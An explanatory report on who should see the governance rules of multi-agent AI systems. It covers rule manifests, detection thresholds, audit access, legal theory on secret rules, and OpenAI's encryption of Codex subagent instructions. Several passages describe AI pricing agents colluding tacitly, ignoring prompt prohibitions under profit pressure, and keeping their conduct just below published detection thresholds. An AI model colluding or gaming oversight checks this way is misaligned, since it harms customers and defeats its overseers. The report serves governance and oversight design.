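# Tiered visibility of governance rules in multi-agent AI systems: what developers, oversight bodies and regulators can see

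## What are the governance rules of a multi-agent AI system, and who needs to read them?

Tiered visibility is a way of governing a system of AI agents in which different readers see different parts of one set of rules. The rules here include prohibitions, the thresholds at which the system treats conduct as suspect, the code that detects it, the penalties, and the records of past cases. Each of these is a governance artifact. A visibility tier is a class of readers with a right to see the same parts of those artifacts, and the version a tier receives is its view.

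An AI agent here means a large language model inside a program that lets it work in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, do not count a language model without this loop as an agent. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. They may do so through a message, a call to another firm's software, a file that both can edit, or just a price that one agent posts and another observes.

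### Why the rules sit outside any one agent

Who can make rules for a multi-agent system depends on who controls the agents, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can reconfigure or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate or take from whoever runs the environment. Open environments have no common rules, and an organisation that sends an agent there does best to assume any counterparty may be hostile. Who may read the rules probably matters most under federated governance, because the same rules bind competing firms.

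Multi-agent AI systems are still fairly rare. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with industry in mid-2026 that companies seldom connect agents to each other by design, and that most customer-facing agents do narrow tasks. Pricing is further along, with major retailers already running automated systems that change prices many times a day in response to rivals' live prices, inside marketplaces whose terms another company sets.

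Pricing also shows why it is not enough for each firm to govern its own agent. Suppose that every seller tells its agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, and prices drift above the competitive level. This results from how the agents interact, even though none of them has sent a message, broken an instruction or malfunctioned. Reid and colleagues report a similar effect with older, simpler software in German petrol retailing, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the adoption of pricing algorithms. A firm that inspected only its own agent would find little amiss, and it could not inspect the others because each company's logs and monitoring cover only its own systems. It might not be keen to look either, since collusion would raise its profits at its customers' expense.

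*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prohibition in an agent's prompt works only to the extent that the agent's training or current goal disposes it to comply. An agent under pressure to earn may ignore the prohibition. The paper proposes putting the rules in a public data structure separate from the agents. Software then enforces the rules by monitoring what the agents do and attaching penalties to their actions, whatever their training or goals.

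### A manifest, part by part

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues published the most fully worked example of such a structure in January 2026, in *Institutional AI* (the two companion papers share a main title). They built it for a simulated market with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm and decided every round how much of each product to make. The danger was market division, in which each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival.

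The rules were written in a manifest, a machine-readable file that also states how violations are detected and what consequences follow. Two programs applied the manifest. The Oracle computed statistics from public market data, without using a language model, and opened a case when the statistics crossed a threshold. The Controller imposed the consequences, but only those listed in the manifest. In this simulation, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance and 5.6% of runs with it.

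The manifest begins with states and transitions. A firm is always in one of five states: active, warning, fined, credited or suspended. Bad conduct moves it from active to warning, then to fined, then to suspended, which shuts it out of the market for a fixed time. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can return to active by keeping a clean record or earning credits. Every transition has a fixed key made up of the rule's identifier and the move, so anyone can later look up which rule produced which sanction.

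The policy program uses the Oracle's case and the firm's current state to decide which transition to request from the Controller. The Controller then checks that the transition exists, that the firm is in the right state for it, and that any waiting period has passed. Over 90 governed runs, the Controller suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other suspension requests because the firms had not coordinated continuously for long enough.

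The parameters, which the paper calls the policy surface, come next. A fine is 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can use it to lower a fine by one level. A firm gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration as the sum of the squared market shares. For two firms, it runs from 0.5 (an equal split) to 1 (a monopoly). The manifest sets the limit at 0.65, or a split of about 77 to 23.

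Behind these numbers stands a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss if it does. If collusion were worth $500 a round and the chance of a sanction were one in four, the sanction would have to cost at least $2,000. The paper defines Δπ per round but p over a monitoring window, so the condition is strictly sufficient only when the window is a single round. Over a longer window, the firm collects the extra profit several times. Monitoring rules raise p and the fine schedule sets S, so readers need both to judge whether the rules deter collusion.

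The execution contracts specify when a sanction takes effect, how the system numbers its cases, when a state expires, and what wording the firms receive. These details would otherwise be buried in program code. Because the contracts record them, an outsider who has the manifest and the right version of the software can replay a run and should get the same sanctions.

Two digests identify the manifest. A digest is a short value that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the input produces a different value. One digest covers the content of the rules in a standardised form. The other covers the exact bytes of the file, so a change in spacing would alter only that digest. Readers can use the digests to confirm which rules were in force, but not to judge whether the rules are good.

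The last item is the log, where the software can add entries but cannot change old ones. Each entry records a transition that the Controller carried out or refused, along with the case number, the transition's key, the timing, any fine or credit, and the digest of the manifest that applied. These entries and the evidence for each case make up the case log.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the manifest public, but the firms' agents worked only from a short notice in their prompts each round. The notice named three monitored categories (synchronised changes, lasting market division and market concentration) but gave no detection thresholds. It also gave the firm's own status, how to recover, and the other firm's status, which revealed something about that firm's record. So even a design that aims at openness gave the agents a narrower view of the rules than the full manifest.

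### How one rule is written

The individual rules follow a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995 for describing human institutions. In plain words its slots are "who, must, what, when, or else", and a later version adds the object of the action. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write their central rule like this:

| Slot | Question | The rule on independent decisions |
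|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | Must |
| Aim | Do what? | Choose quantities independently |
| Object | Regarding what? | Its output of each product |
| Condition | When? | The Oracle detects evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | With what consequence? | The firm moves from active to warning |

The slots also distinguish strategies, norms and rules, which people conflate in ordinary speech. A statement with only a who, a what and a when describes a strategy. Adding "must" makes it a norm, and adding "or else" makes the norm a rule. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an instruction in a prompt is therefore only a norm, since there is no definite consequence when an agent ignores it.

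The rule's "when" slot gives the event that triggers enforcement, rather than the circumstances in which the duty holds, and it identifies that event by referring to the Oracle. Someone who reads the rule learns what firms must do and what happens if they fail, but not what counts as evidence of failure. That is set out in the detection rule, which contains the signals and thresholds the system uses to decide whether a violation has probably occurred. An operator can therefore publish the full text of the rule while keeping the detection rule private.

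### Rules that travel with the agent

A manifest of this kind belongs to the system, whereas *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposed attaching the rules to the agent. A Policy Card is a machine-readable file with ten sections, including the agent's scope, its permitted actions, its duties, the events it must log and the outside standards that each part of the card serves. Each control on an action allows it, denies it or requires escalation to a human.

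One of Mavračić's examples is a bank's payments agent. It may send a payment by itself if the customer has passed the identity check, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted enough, the sanctions screen is clear, the amount is at most 2,000 and the payee is not new. A risk score of 0.70 or more sends the payment to a supervisor. A failed identity check blocks it. The bank keeps the logs for 90 days and reviews the detectors every 14 days.

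Where the rules are kept affects who has to read them. An agent that applies its own card has to read the thresholds on it, while in the simulated market the Oracle applied the thresholds and the firms never needed them. A card also suits some rules better than others. A payments agent can check the size of its own payment, but collusion is a pattern across several firms, so someone has to measure it from outside. For systems with many agents, Mavračić suggests that each agent could carry its own card and publish proof of compliance for the others to verify. As a possible future extension, he also proposes encrypting parts of a card so that only oversight agents or regulators can read them.

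Some settings have little need for tiered visibility. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) describes a manifest for open-source projects, with a plain-text version for people and a structured version for machines. Human contributors, their coding agents, the project's maintainers and the maintainers' review agents all work from the same rules. That seems reasonable where the code is public and the participants keep few commercial secrets from one another.

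### Who reads the rules, and for what

In a commercial system, the readers have less in common. The agents need information about what is prohibited, what the penalties are and how to regain good standing. A fine can deter an agent only if the agent accounts for it when choosing what to do. Developers, the companies that build the agents or the models inside them, need enough detail to design and test compliant agents, and enough evidence to contest sanctions they think are mistaken.

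The operator, which runs the system and applies its rules, needs to see more of them than any other reader, because it must set thresholds, maintain the detectors and act on cases. Different staff within the operator need different information. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners and draws on a survey of 370 executives who take part in AI governance decisions. It found that senior executives would use an agent's documentation to learn who owns the agent and how risky it is, while security staff want the fine detail so they can limit what the agent can reach. In the survey, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of transparent audit trails. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the survey figures measure what executives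 say they want, which may differ from what they would use.

Other firms in the system want to know that the rules bind their rivals too. When a problem involves more than one company, they also need records that can be combined. Reid and colleagues describe how an investigation breaks down when each organisation holds only its own part of the trace. Firms don't need to see a competitor's detailed trading data for either purpose, and there are good reasons why they shouldn't.

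Oversight bodies, such as an internal audit team or an outside auditor, have no legal power over the system but must say whether it works as its operator claims. To do that, they must compare the stated rules with the code and the sanction records, because the rules alone don't show whether the code applies the stated thresholds or whether the recorded sanctions follow from the rules.

Regulators can demand information and impose penalties, and they can also use information to decide whether the rules need to change. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argued that if agents find new ways to collude, public authorities may need new rules and wider powers of investigation, and that they cannot judge this without information on how agents operate in practice. Pierucci and colleagues count it as an advantage that regulators can inspect manifests without access to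 the agents' proprietary code. This is useful, but a manifest shows only the promised response to collusion. To find out whether the detectors catch any, a regulator needs the code and the case log.

The public includes the customers who pay the higher prices. They have an interest in knowing what the rules forbid and whether anyone enforces them, but they have little use for a detector's source code.

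### A marketplace with eight fields

An invented marketplace makes the conflict between these needs concrete. Three companies sell the same kinds of household goods on it, and each has developed a pricing agent that resets its prices through the day. A fourth company operates the marketplace. An outside auditor is the oversight body, and the national competition authority is the regulator. The marketplace's rule set has eight fields:

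1. Who is governed: every pricing agent on the marketplace and the company behind it.
2. The ban on collusion: agents must set their prices independently.
3. The sanction ladder: a warning, then a fine, then suspension from trading.
4. Appeal and restoration: how a company contests a sanction, and how its agent returns to good standing.
5. Detection signals: the patterns that the operator looks for, such as prices that rise together.
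6. Detection thresholds: the numbers that turn a pattern into a case, say three joint rises of at least 4% within a week.
7. Detector code: the program that computes the signals and compares them with the thresholds.
8. The case log: suspected violations, the evidence for them and the action taken, including the firms' trading data.

Most of this has a counterpart in the simulated market, but appeal does not. The five-state graph has ways for a firm to return to good standing but no step at which the firm can dispute the finding against it. Reid and colleagues include dispute resolution among the terms a shared agreement can set, and companies with real money at stake would presumably insist on it.

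How these fields are used depends on who can read them. Pierucci and colleagues want the rules to be legible to agents, operators and auditors, while Reid and colleagues hold that participants must not know what triggers an automatic halt, or their agents will game it. A seller with the thresholds and the detector code could use them to keep its agent just below the point of detection. A seller with the full case log would have its rivals' trading data, which would make collusion easier. But if only the operator can read these fields, nobody else can tell whether it treats the three companies alike or whether the detector works. No reader should automatically get all eight fields, but someone must be able to check them all, including whether they are consistent with one another.

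## What do developers want kept confidential, and what does secrecy cost oversight?

Companies usually give four reasons for keeping governance artifacts confidential. The artifacts may contain trade secrets, help attackers, expose personal or customer data, or let a rival copy a model from its outputs. How good each reason is depends largely on who the reader would be. A company that publishes its detector code loses control of it. It keeps much more control if it shows the code to a bound auditor, meaning one with an enforceable duty to keep the material confidential and use it only for the audit. (A further worry, that agents will game any threshold they can read, concerns the agents under the rules more than outside readers.)

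### Whom disclosure would harm

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the marketplace with three sellers, each seller's pricing strategy probably qualifies, and the operator's detector code may too. A rival who obtained either could copy in days what the owner took years to develop, and no court could undo the disclosure. The owner would bear most of the loss, but the public may also lose if companies stop investing in better detectors.

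Disclosure does harm when competitors use the information, and an auditor bound by confidentiality doesn't compete with the seller. Some risk remains, because an audit firm may work for several sellers and its staff may later join one of them. That risk justifies rules on conflicts of interest, but hardly justifies refusing an audit. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, note that companies often cite intellectual property to justify opacity, but that disclosure carries similar risks in finance, where audits are standard.

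Security can be a stronger reason for secrecy, because a leak can harm more people. Suppose the operator's files show how agents prove their identity to the marketplace, or reveal an unrepaired flaw in the detector. An attacker with those files could post prices in a seller's name or erase cases, harming sellers and their customers as well as the operator. Disclosure even to a well-meaning auditor bound by confidentiality carries some of the same risk as wider disclosure, because a thief could take the files from the auditor's computer. The operator can reduce this risk by having the auditor inspect the code on the operator's own machines. The operator can also withhold passwords and signing keys, since the auditor can check how the operator manages them without having access to them. Once the operator has repaired a flaw, most of the reason for hiding it is gone.

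Logs can also hold customers' names, addresses, purchases and complaints. Disclosing these would harm customers, who have no part in the dispute between the company and its overseers and whose privacy the company can't waive. A duty of confidentiality makes the harm far smaller than publication would, though a stranger still reads the customers' messages. An auditor looking for collusion seldom needs names, but it is hard to remove enough information to protect customers without spoiling the evidence.

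The remaining reason for secrecy is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Messages between agents are valuable for this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, because they can help bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one's level. The stronger model's developer then loses part of the return on its investment. But distillation normally takes a great many examples, so an auditor who reads a few hundred messages to investigate a complaint could do little with them, even if the contract allowed it. The case for withholding messages from customers is stronger, since a developer can't easily tell an honest customer from one who is collecting data for a rival.

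None of these grounds for confidentiality covers the first four of the marketplace's eight fields: who is governed, what the rules forbid, how sanctions escalate and how to appeal. Disclosing them harms no legitimate interest of the company. The grounds apply mainly to the detector code and the case log, and even there they are much stronger reasons to exclude rivals and the public than to exclude an auditor bound by confidentiality.

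### Tracing failures and assigning responsibility

Secrecy does little to hinder oversight until a system fails. An investigator then has to find out which agent went wrong and at what step, and the agent that did the damage may have acted correctly on bad information. Suppose a seller's agent halves its prices. It may have misread its instructions, received a false stock figure from a warehouse agent, or responded sensibly to a rival's mistake. The price changes look the same in each case, so the investigator needs to know what instructions and information the agent had received.

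People who build these systems describe the same need. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as design and product management. All of them had built a multi-agent tool or working prototype and used it in their daily work. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews and coded the transcripts for themes. Only one interview question was explicitly about transparency, but participants kept returning to the subject when discussing other things.

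Several participants wanted a log of what passed between agents. One said the basics were what information an agent had fetched, which tool it had picked, the reasons for both, and how the agents had interacted. Another wanted to see what information an agent had at each moment, because its decisions could go wrong there. Developers wanted detailed traces, while some participants thought a summary of what the system does and how well would serve users better. Naik and colleagues warn that such summaries may leave out what a compliance audit requires, which suggests that no single view can serve developers, users and auditors.

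The "catch-22" in the title refers to one participant's observation that transparency is crucial for long-term trust, but companies first want to know whether the system works at all. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. That is a problem for oversight, because nobody can recover messages the system didn't save. The study had thirteen participants at one company, so it can't show how common these views are, and it didn't measure whether logs make investigations faster. The participants were also talking about systems they had built themselves, which an outside auditor would know much less about.

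When several firms are involved, the cause of a failure also affects who should pay for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) approaches this through the law and economics of agency, which deal with one party acting on behalf of another. The party that delegates a task typically knows less than the agent about how it is being carried out. Without a detailed record of misconduct, that party can't remedy it or design measures to prevent it from happening again.

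When firms dispute who caused a harm, one may hold the record the other needs. Suppose a seller's agent joins a price rise. The seller blames the operator's demand forecast, and the operator blames the seller's instructions. The operator holds the forecast and the seller holds the instructions, so each has the document that could prove the other right and a reason to release only what helps its own case. If neither has to disclose its records, the customers who overpaid will probably bear the loss.

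Openness wouldn't settle every such dispute. Alaskar (2026) found in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* that a log can look authoritative and still name the wrong agent as a message's sender. Kolt writes that complete monitoring is rarely possible even for human agents, and that AI agents may act too fast and too unpredictably for people to follow. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways. Confidentiality may also help overseers, because staff who expect every log entry to reach a competitor's lawyers will presumably write less down.

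### Testing a company's own account

An overseer must also be able to show when a company's description of its system is wrong. This requires good enough data, and Zaccour and colleagues tried to find out how far data quality can fall before an audit misleads. They trained models on two public datasets. One covered 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance.

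The researchers then took the auditor's part and estimated whether each model treated racial groups differently. They first used the best data available, then repeated the audit with restricted or damaged data, over 100 random divisions of each dataset into training and audit samples. They compared three levels of access:

| What the auditor received | When the estimates were reliable | What made them unreliable |
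|---|---|---|
| Totals of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with random noise added to protect individuals | In most conditions | Very strong noise, or small samples |
| Individual records and the model's predictions | With a reasonably large and complete sample | Small samples, missing variables, gaps concentrated in one group, or synthetic records |
| Individual records without predictions, so that the auditor had to train a copy of the model | With a larger sample and accurate knowledge of the model's design | The same problems, plus errors in the copy |

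Poor data could reverse the finding. In one test, the true difference between Black and white parolees was seven percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed the wrong group at a disadvantage. Missing values also made estimates less reliable. When only 1% of the disadvantaged group's values were missing from the most important variables, 72% of estimates stayed within the range that the full data gave. For auditors who had to train a copy of the model, 25% of estimates stayed within that range.

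Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, did worst. Companies like it because no record belongs to a real person. In every test where the model was biased, synthetic data understated the bias. One of the four methods of generating it made treatment look equal however biased the model was. An auditor who relied on such data might certify a discriminatory system as fair, and the company could truthfully say it had cooperated.

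Simple totals perform well, so privacy is a weak reason for refusing to share any data. Zaccour and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which the national human rights institute investigated a tax authority's system for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The institute had only totals of this kind, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

An auditor can use totals to answer a question chosen in advance, such as whether the marketplace operator fines the three sellers at similar rates, but not to learn why it fined one seller and spared another in similar circumstances. With only three sellers, there may also be too few cases for noisy totals to be informative. Collusion is probably harder to audit than the disparities in this study, because it shows in the order and timing of price changes, which totals omit. To audit collusion, the auditor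 needs individual records and needs to know what the company has removed from them.

### How OpenAI encrypted the instructions between its agents

In June 2026 OpenAI made part of the agent record in Codex, its coding tool, unreadable to users. The Codex client is open source and runs commands on the programmer's own machine, while the models run on OpenAI's servers. On a complex job, a main agent can divide the work among several subagents and give each a separate instruction. OpenAI's *Subagents*, documentation from May 2026, explained how a programmer could switch between the subagents' threads and inspect them. At the time, the log on the programmer's machine held the instructions in plain text.

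*Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives an example from before the change: "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." After OpenAI merged the change on 5 June, the same entry contained only ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. The process has four steps:

1. The main agent produces an instruction on OpenAI's servers, and the servers encrypt it before sending it to the programmer's machine.
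2. The client stores the ciphertext but has no means of decrypting it.
3. To start the subagent, the client sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and give the subagent the plain instruction.

The encryption covers the instruction that starts a subagent and any later messages or follow-up tasks for it. The programmer can still see which commands the subagent runs, which files it changes and what it reports at the end. OpenAI deliberately removed the preview of encrypted tasks in the new version of the multi-agent system, but left an older version unchanged.

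Codex had never been fully transparent, as OpenAI already encrypted the models' reasoning and the condensed history that Codex carries forward when a conversation grows too long. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that instructions are different because they set another agent to work. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the programmer needs to know whether the main agent gave a bad order or the subagent misunderstood a good one, but the log now shows the deletion without the order. Codex can also ask the programmer to approve a subagent's command, which is harder to judge without knowing the task behind it.

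The models affected changed over the summer. The Decoder reported that programmers using GPT-5.5 temporarily couldn't turn off the encryption, and that OpenAI then apparently returned that model to readable messages. Encryption remained compulsory for Sol and Terra, the larger versions of GPT-5.6, but not for Luna, the smallest. Some programmers found that subagents failed to start because the system couldn't decrypt its own messages.

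The main complaint, Ignat Remizov's *Regression*, appeared on GitHub, the website where OpenAI publishes the client's code. Remizov objected that the change had removed a readable audit trail. (In software, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work.) According to Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, Remizov is chief technology officer of a payment service called Zolvat and filed the complaint on 13 June.

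*Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes Remizov's proposal, which would let OpenAI keep encryption. The subagent would still receive its instruction as ciphertext, and Codex would save a readable copy in the programmer's local history and logs. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a modified client that demonstrates the idea with three settings: encrypted, encrypted with an audit copy, and plain text. The copy would help with debugging, but because it would be separate from the ciphertext, a programmer without the key would need further proof that it matched the instruction the subagent received.

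On 27 July Vaughan wrote that the complaint was still open and that OpenAI had not officially responded. By November, OpenAI was offering outside software companies a multi-agent feature, still in beta, for the GPT-5.6 models and newer ones up to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's servers start the subagents and pass messages between them, while the customer's software runs any of the customer's own tools that an agent calls. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since restored a readable copy of the instructions in Codex.

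OpenAI has not explained why it made the change, so every account of its motives is conjecture. Some users suspect it wants to stop rivals from training on the messages. Others think it is protecting the way its main agent divides up work, which would be a trade secret. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, because OpenAI already encrypts some intermediate data so that customers can send it back later without OpenAI storing it in readable form. Another suggestion is that encryption protects the messages from alteration in transit.

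Remizov's request would conflict with some of these motives but not others. If OpenAI wants to avoid storing readable text on its own servers, or to prevent tampering, a copy on the programmer's machine would hardly interfere. If it wants to stop distillation or protect a trade secret, the copy would defeat the purpose, because a rival could install Codex and collect the messages. Even without the copy, the protection is only partial, since the subagents' commands and results stay readable and are useful training material too. Until OpenAI gives its reason, outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy is proportionate to it.

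The encrypted messages are instructions for particular jobs, not formal rules for a whole system, but they may contain limits, such as an order to leave a database alone. Anyone judging the subagent's conduct would judge it against these instructions. OpenAI created two visibility tiers when it encrypted them in a software update. It can read the instructions but the programmer can't, and the design gives auditors no way to decrypt them. OpenAI is also an interested party, because a bad instruction from the main agent would point to a fault in its own model. OpenAI says it keeps detailed records of its own use of Codex so that it can understand and audit what an agent did.

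An auditor with access to the plain text could settle a dispute over a deleted file by reading a handful of messages. The messages would stay encrypted for everyone else, and if the auditor had a duty of confidentiality, this access would do little harm whichever of the suspected motives explains the encryption. Programmers would still need their own logs for everyday debugging, because they must get answers within minutes, often before approving the next command.

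## Should those who are governed see the rules used to detect violations?

An auditor who learns a detection threshold can check it and has nothing to gain by evading it. The case for showing the threshold to a seller's agent is less clear, because the agent can then keep its conduct just below it. Lawyers have long had a similar argument about whether people must be able to read every rule that officials apply to them.

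### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that laws should be public. He imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. In one of them, Rex writes a code and decides cases by it but keeps it secret, and his subjects resent not knowing the rules by which he judges them. Fuller concluded from these failures that rules must be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and that officials must apply them as announced.

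The obvious reason to publish a rule is that people can't follow it if they can't find out what it is. Fuller accepted that most people never read most laws, but thought publication mattered anyway because those who do read a rule can criticise it and notice when officials disregard it. Both reasons apply to a detection threshold. A seller that can't see a 4% threshold can't object that joint price rises of that size are normal when wholesale costs go up. It also can't find out whether the operator uses 4% for its agent and 6% for a favoured rival's.

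Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, argued that some legal rules are addressed only to officials. He took the idea from Jeremy Bentham, who observed that a ban on stealing and an order to judges to hang thieves are two laws, which require different acts from different people. In Dan-Cohen's terms, conduct rules guide the public and decision rules guide officials. A single sentence in a statute often contains both, so he proposes a thought experiment to separate them. Suppose the public and the officials live in two soundproof rooms, a condition he calls acoustic separation, and lawmakers can send different messages to each. Conduct rules are the ones lawmakers would want to send to the public's room, and decision rules are the ones they would want to send to the officials' room.

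Dan-Cohen's main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime under threat. Punishing that person seems unfair, since the judge might have given in too. But if everyone knows that courts excuse people who act under threat, some will give in to threats they could have resisted. If the public and judges were in separate soundproof rooms, lawmakers could tell the public only that the act is a crime, and tell judges to excuse people who did it under duress. The law would keep its full deterrent effect and still treat defendants fairly.

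Real societies have no such rooms, but Dan-Cohen thinks partial separation is common because some legal messages reach officials more easily than they reach the public. He concludes that the law can use this separation without violating the rule of law, though doing so raises moral dilemmas. He insists that he is describing the practice, not recommending it.

Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, doubted that the criminal law works this way and thought that it shouldn't. Several of his objections carry over to secret thresholds:

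- **Unequal knowledge.** Officials, prisoners and law professors learn the decision rules while other people don't. On a marketplace, a large seller could hire the operator's former engineer, or run enough agents to probe the detector. A small seller could do neither, so secrecy would favour the firms best placed to get round it.
- **Leaks.** In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, who had killed a companion for food, and declared that necessity was no defence. But newspapers had already assured readers that the government would spare the men, and the judges came into court without the black caps that they customarily wore to pass a death sentence. The officials themselves gave the decision rule away. An operator gives away a little of its threshold with every warning it sends.
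- **Excessive caution.** When people can't tell where the law begins to bite, they avoid lawful conduct that comes near the line. An honest seller might put off a justified price rise just because a rival had raised its prices that week.

Singer also thought that people lose respect for law when the announced rules are much harsher than the ones officials apply. The description reminded him of Soviet law, which had a vague offence of "parasitism" and courts that did not publish all their decisions.

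Dan-Cohen's hidden rule on duress is more lenient than the public one, and he points out that people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. A hidden detection threshold, however, can be either too lenient or too harsh. It is lenient to sellers that collude too mildly to reach it, but harsh to sellers that set their prices independently and happened to raise them together. If the operator automatically fines a seller that set its prices independently, that seller has obeyed the published ban but is punished under a rule it couldn't read, as with Rex's secret code.

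The operator can avoid this by using the threshold only to open a case. The seller would then pay a fine only if it had broken the published ban, and it could see the evidence and dispute the charge. Police don't have to publish their criteria for stopping cars, provided that courts convict drivers only for breaking traffic laws. In the simulated market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built, crossing a threshold could lead to a warning and then a fine without any hearing. Those thresholds were in effect the law, and by Fuller's standard the firms should have been able to read them.

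Dan-Cohen's test divides the invented marketplace's eight fields fairly clearly. Fields 1 to 4 (who is governed, the ban, the sanctions and the appeals) guide the sellers' conduct. The sanction ladder also instructs the operator, but it can't deter a seller that doesn't know about it. Fields 5 to 7 (the signals, the thresholds and the detector code) guide enforcement. The signals are the borderline case, because a general description such as "prices that rise together" helps an honest seller avoid trouble, while the exact formula is more useful to a dishonest one. The case log in field 8 is a record of decisions, not a rule, so the test doesn't settle who should see it.

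### What publishing a threshold does to deterrence

The value of secrecy depends on how much harder it makes evasion. This can be estimated with the deterrence condition from the simulated market, which requires the probability of a sanction times its size to at least equal the gain from the violation. Suppose the marketplace's sanction costs a seller 400, and two sellers' agents can collude either fully or mildly. The gains below are for each seller.

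| Conduct | Gain | Probability of a sanction | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 100 | 0.3 | 120 | A loss of 20, so the sanction deters it |
| Milder collusion, published threshold | 60 | 0.05 | 20 | A profit of 40, so it pays |
| Milder collusion, secret threshold | 60 | 0.2 | 80 | A loss of 20, so the sanction deters it |

The published threshold fails because the agents can stay just below it. If a case opens after three joint rises of at least 4% in a week, they can raise prices together by 3.9% as often as they like, or stop after the second larger rise. The remaining 5% chance of a sanction comes from complaints, mistakes by the agents and other evidence. With a secret threshold, the agents have to guess which price rises will avoid opening a case, and they sometimes guess wrong.

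The operator could also keep the threshold public and make sanctions more likely, make them larger, or lower the threshold. Milder collusion becomes unprofitable once the probability of a sanction reaches 0.15, or once the sanction reaches 1,200 if the probability stays at 0.05. But tripling the sanction might bankrupt a small seller, and it would do more damage when imposed by mistake. A lower threshold would catch milder collusion, but also more innocent price rises.

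Mistakes matter for deterrence as well as for fairness. If the operator sometimes penalises honest sellers, obeying the ban has an expected cost too. Let q be the probability that an honest seller suffers the sanction. Collusion is then unprofitable only if

(p − q)S ≥ gain

With q at 0.05, full collusion just breaks even, since (0.3 − 0.05) × 400 = 100, and so does milder collusion under a secret threshold, since (0.2 − 0.05) × 400 = 60. If the operator wrongly penalises honest sellers more often than that, both kinds of collusion are profitable. Secrecy can raise q, because honest sellers can't reliably avoid a threshold they don't know. An operator that hides its threshold therefore needs to decide cases more accurately, or it may lose the deterrence it hoped to gain.

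The condition also assumes that agents know roughly how likely they are to be sanctioned. If an agent puts the probability of a sanction for full collusion at 0.2 when it is really 0.3, it expects a penalty of 80, which is less than the gain of 100, so it colludes. The operator will often catch it, but only after customers have overpaid. An operator therefore has a reason to publicise how often it catches collusion, even if it conceals its detection methods.

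A published threshold can still reduce harm. In the example, it stops full collusion and cuts the sellers' gain from 100 to 60. How much harm remains depends on what the threshold measures. If it measures the harm itself, such as how far one firm dominates a product, a firm that stays under the limit has also limited the harm. If it measures a symptom, such as prices that move on the same day, agents can remove the symptom and keep colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own design, where agents might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for thresholds that measure symptoms than for those that measure harm directly.

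### Announcing how much to inspect

An operator can disclose how closely it watches without revealing what it looks for. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use two simple games that help show why.

In their compliance game, Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same kind of inequality to a company under India's data protection law. Complying costs the company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million). The maximum penalty is 250 crore, and they add 100 crore for reputational damage. Compliance is cheaper whenever the combined probability of a breach and a sanction exceeds 10/350, or just under 3%. They conclude that, because penalties are already so large, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. The costs and probabilities are illustrative.

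In Darapaneni and colleagues' inspection game, an auditor can inspect 8 of a company's 20 controls, and an inspection reveals a defect 80% of the time. The probability of finding a given defect is therefore 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%, over three yearly audits. Darapaneni and colleagues don't consider whether the auditor announces its plans, but by their numbers, these probabilities would stay the same if the auditor told the company only that it will inspect eight controls. If the company learned which eight, it could neglect the other twelve without any risk of discovery.

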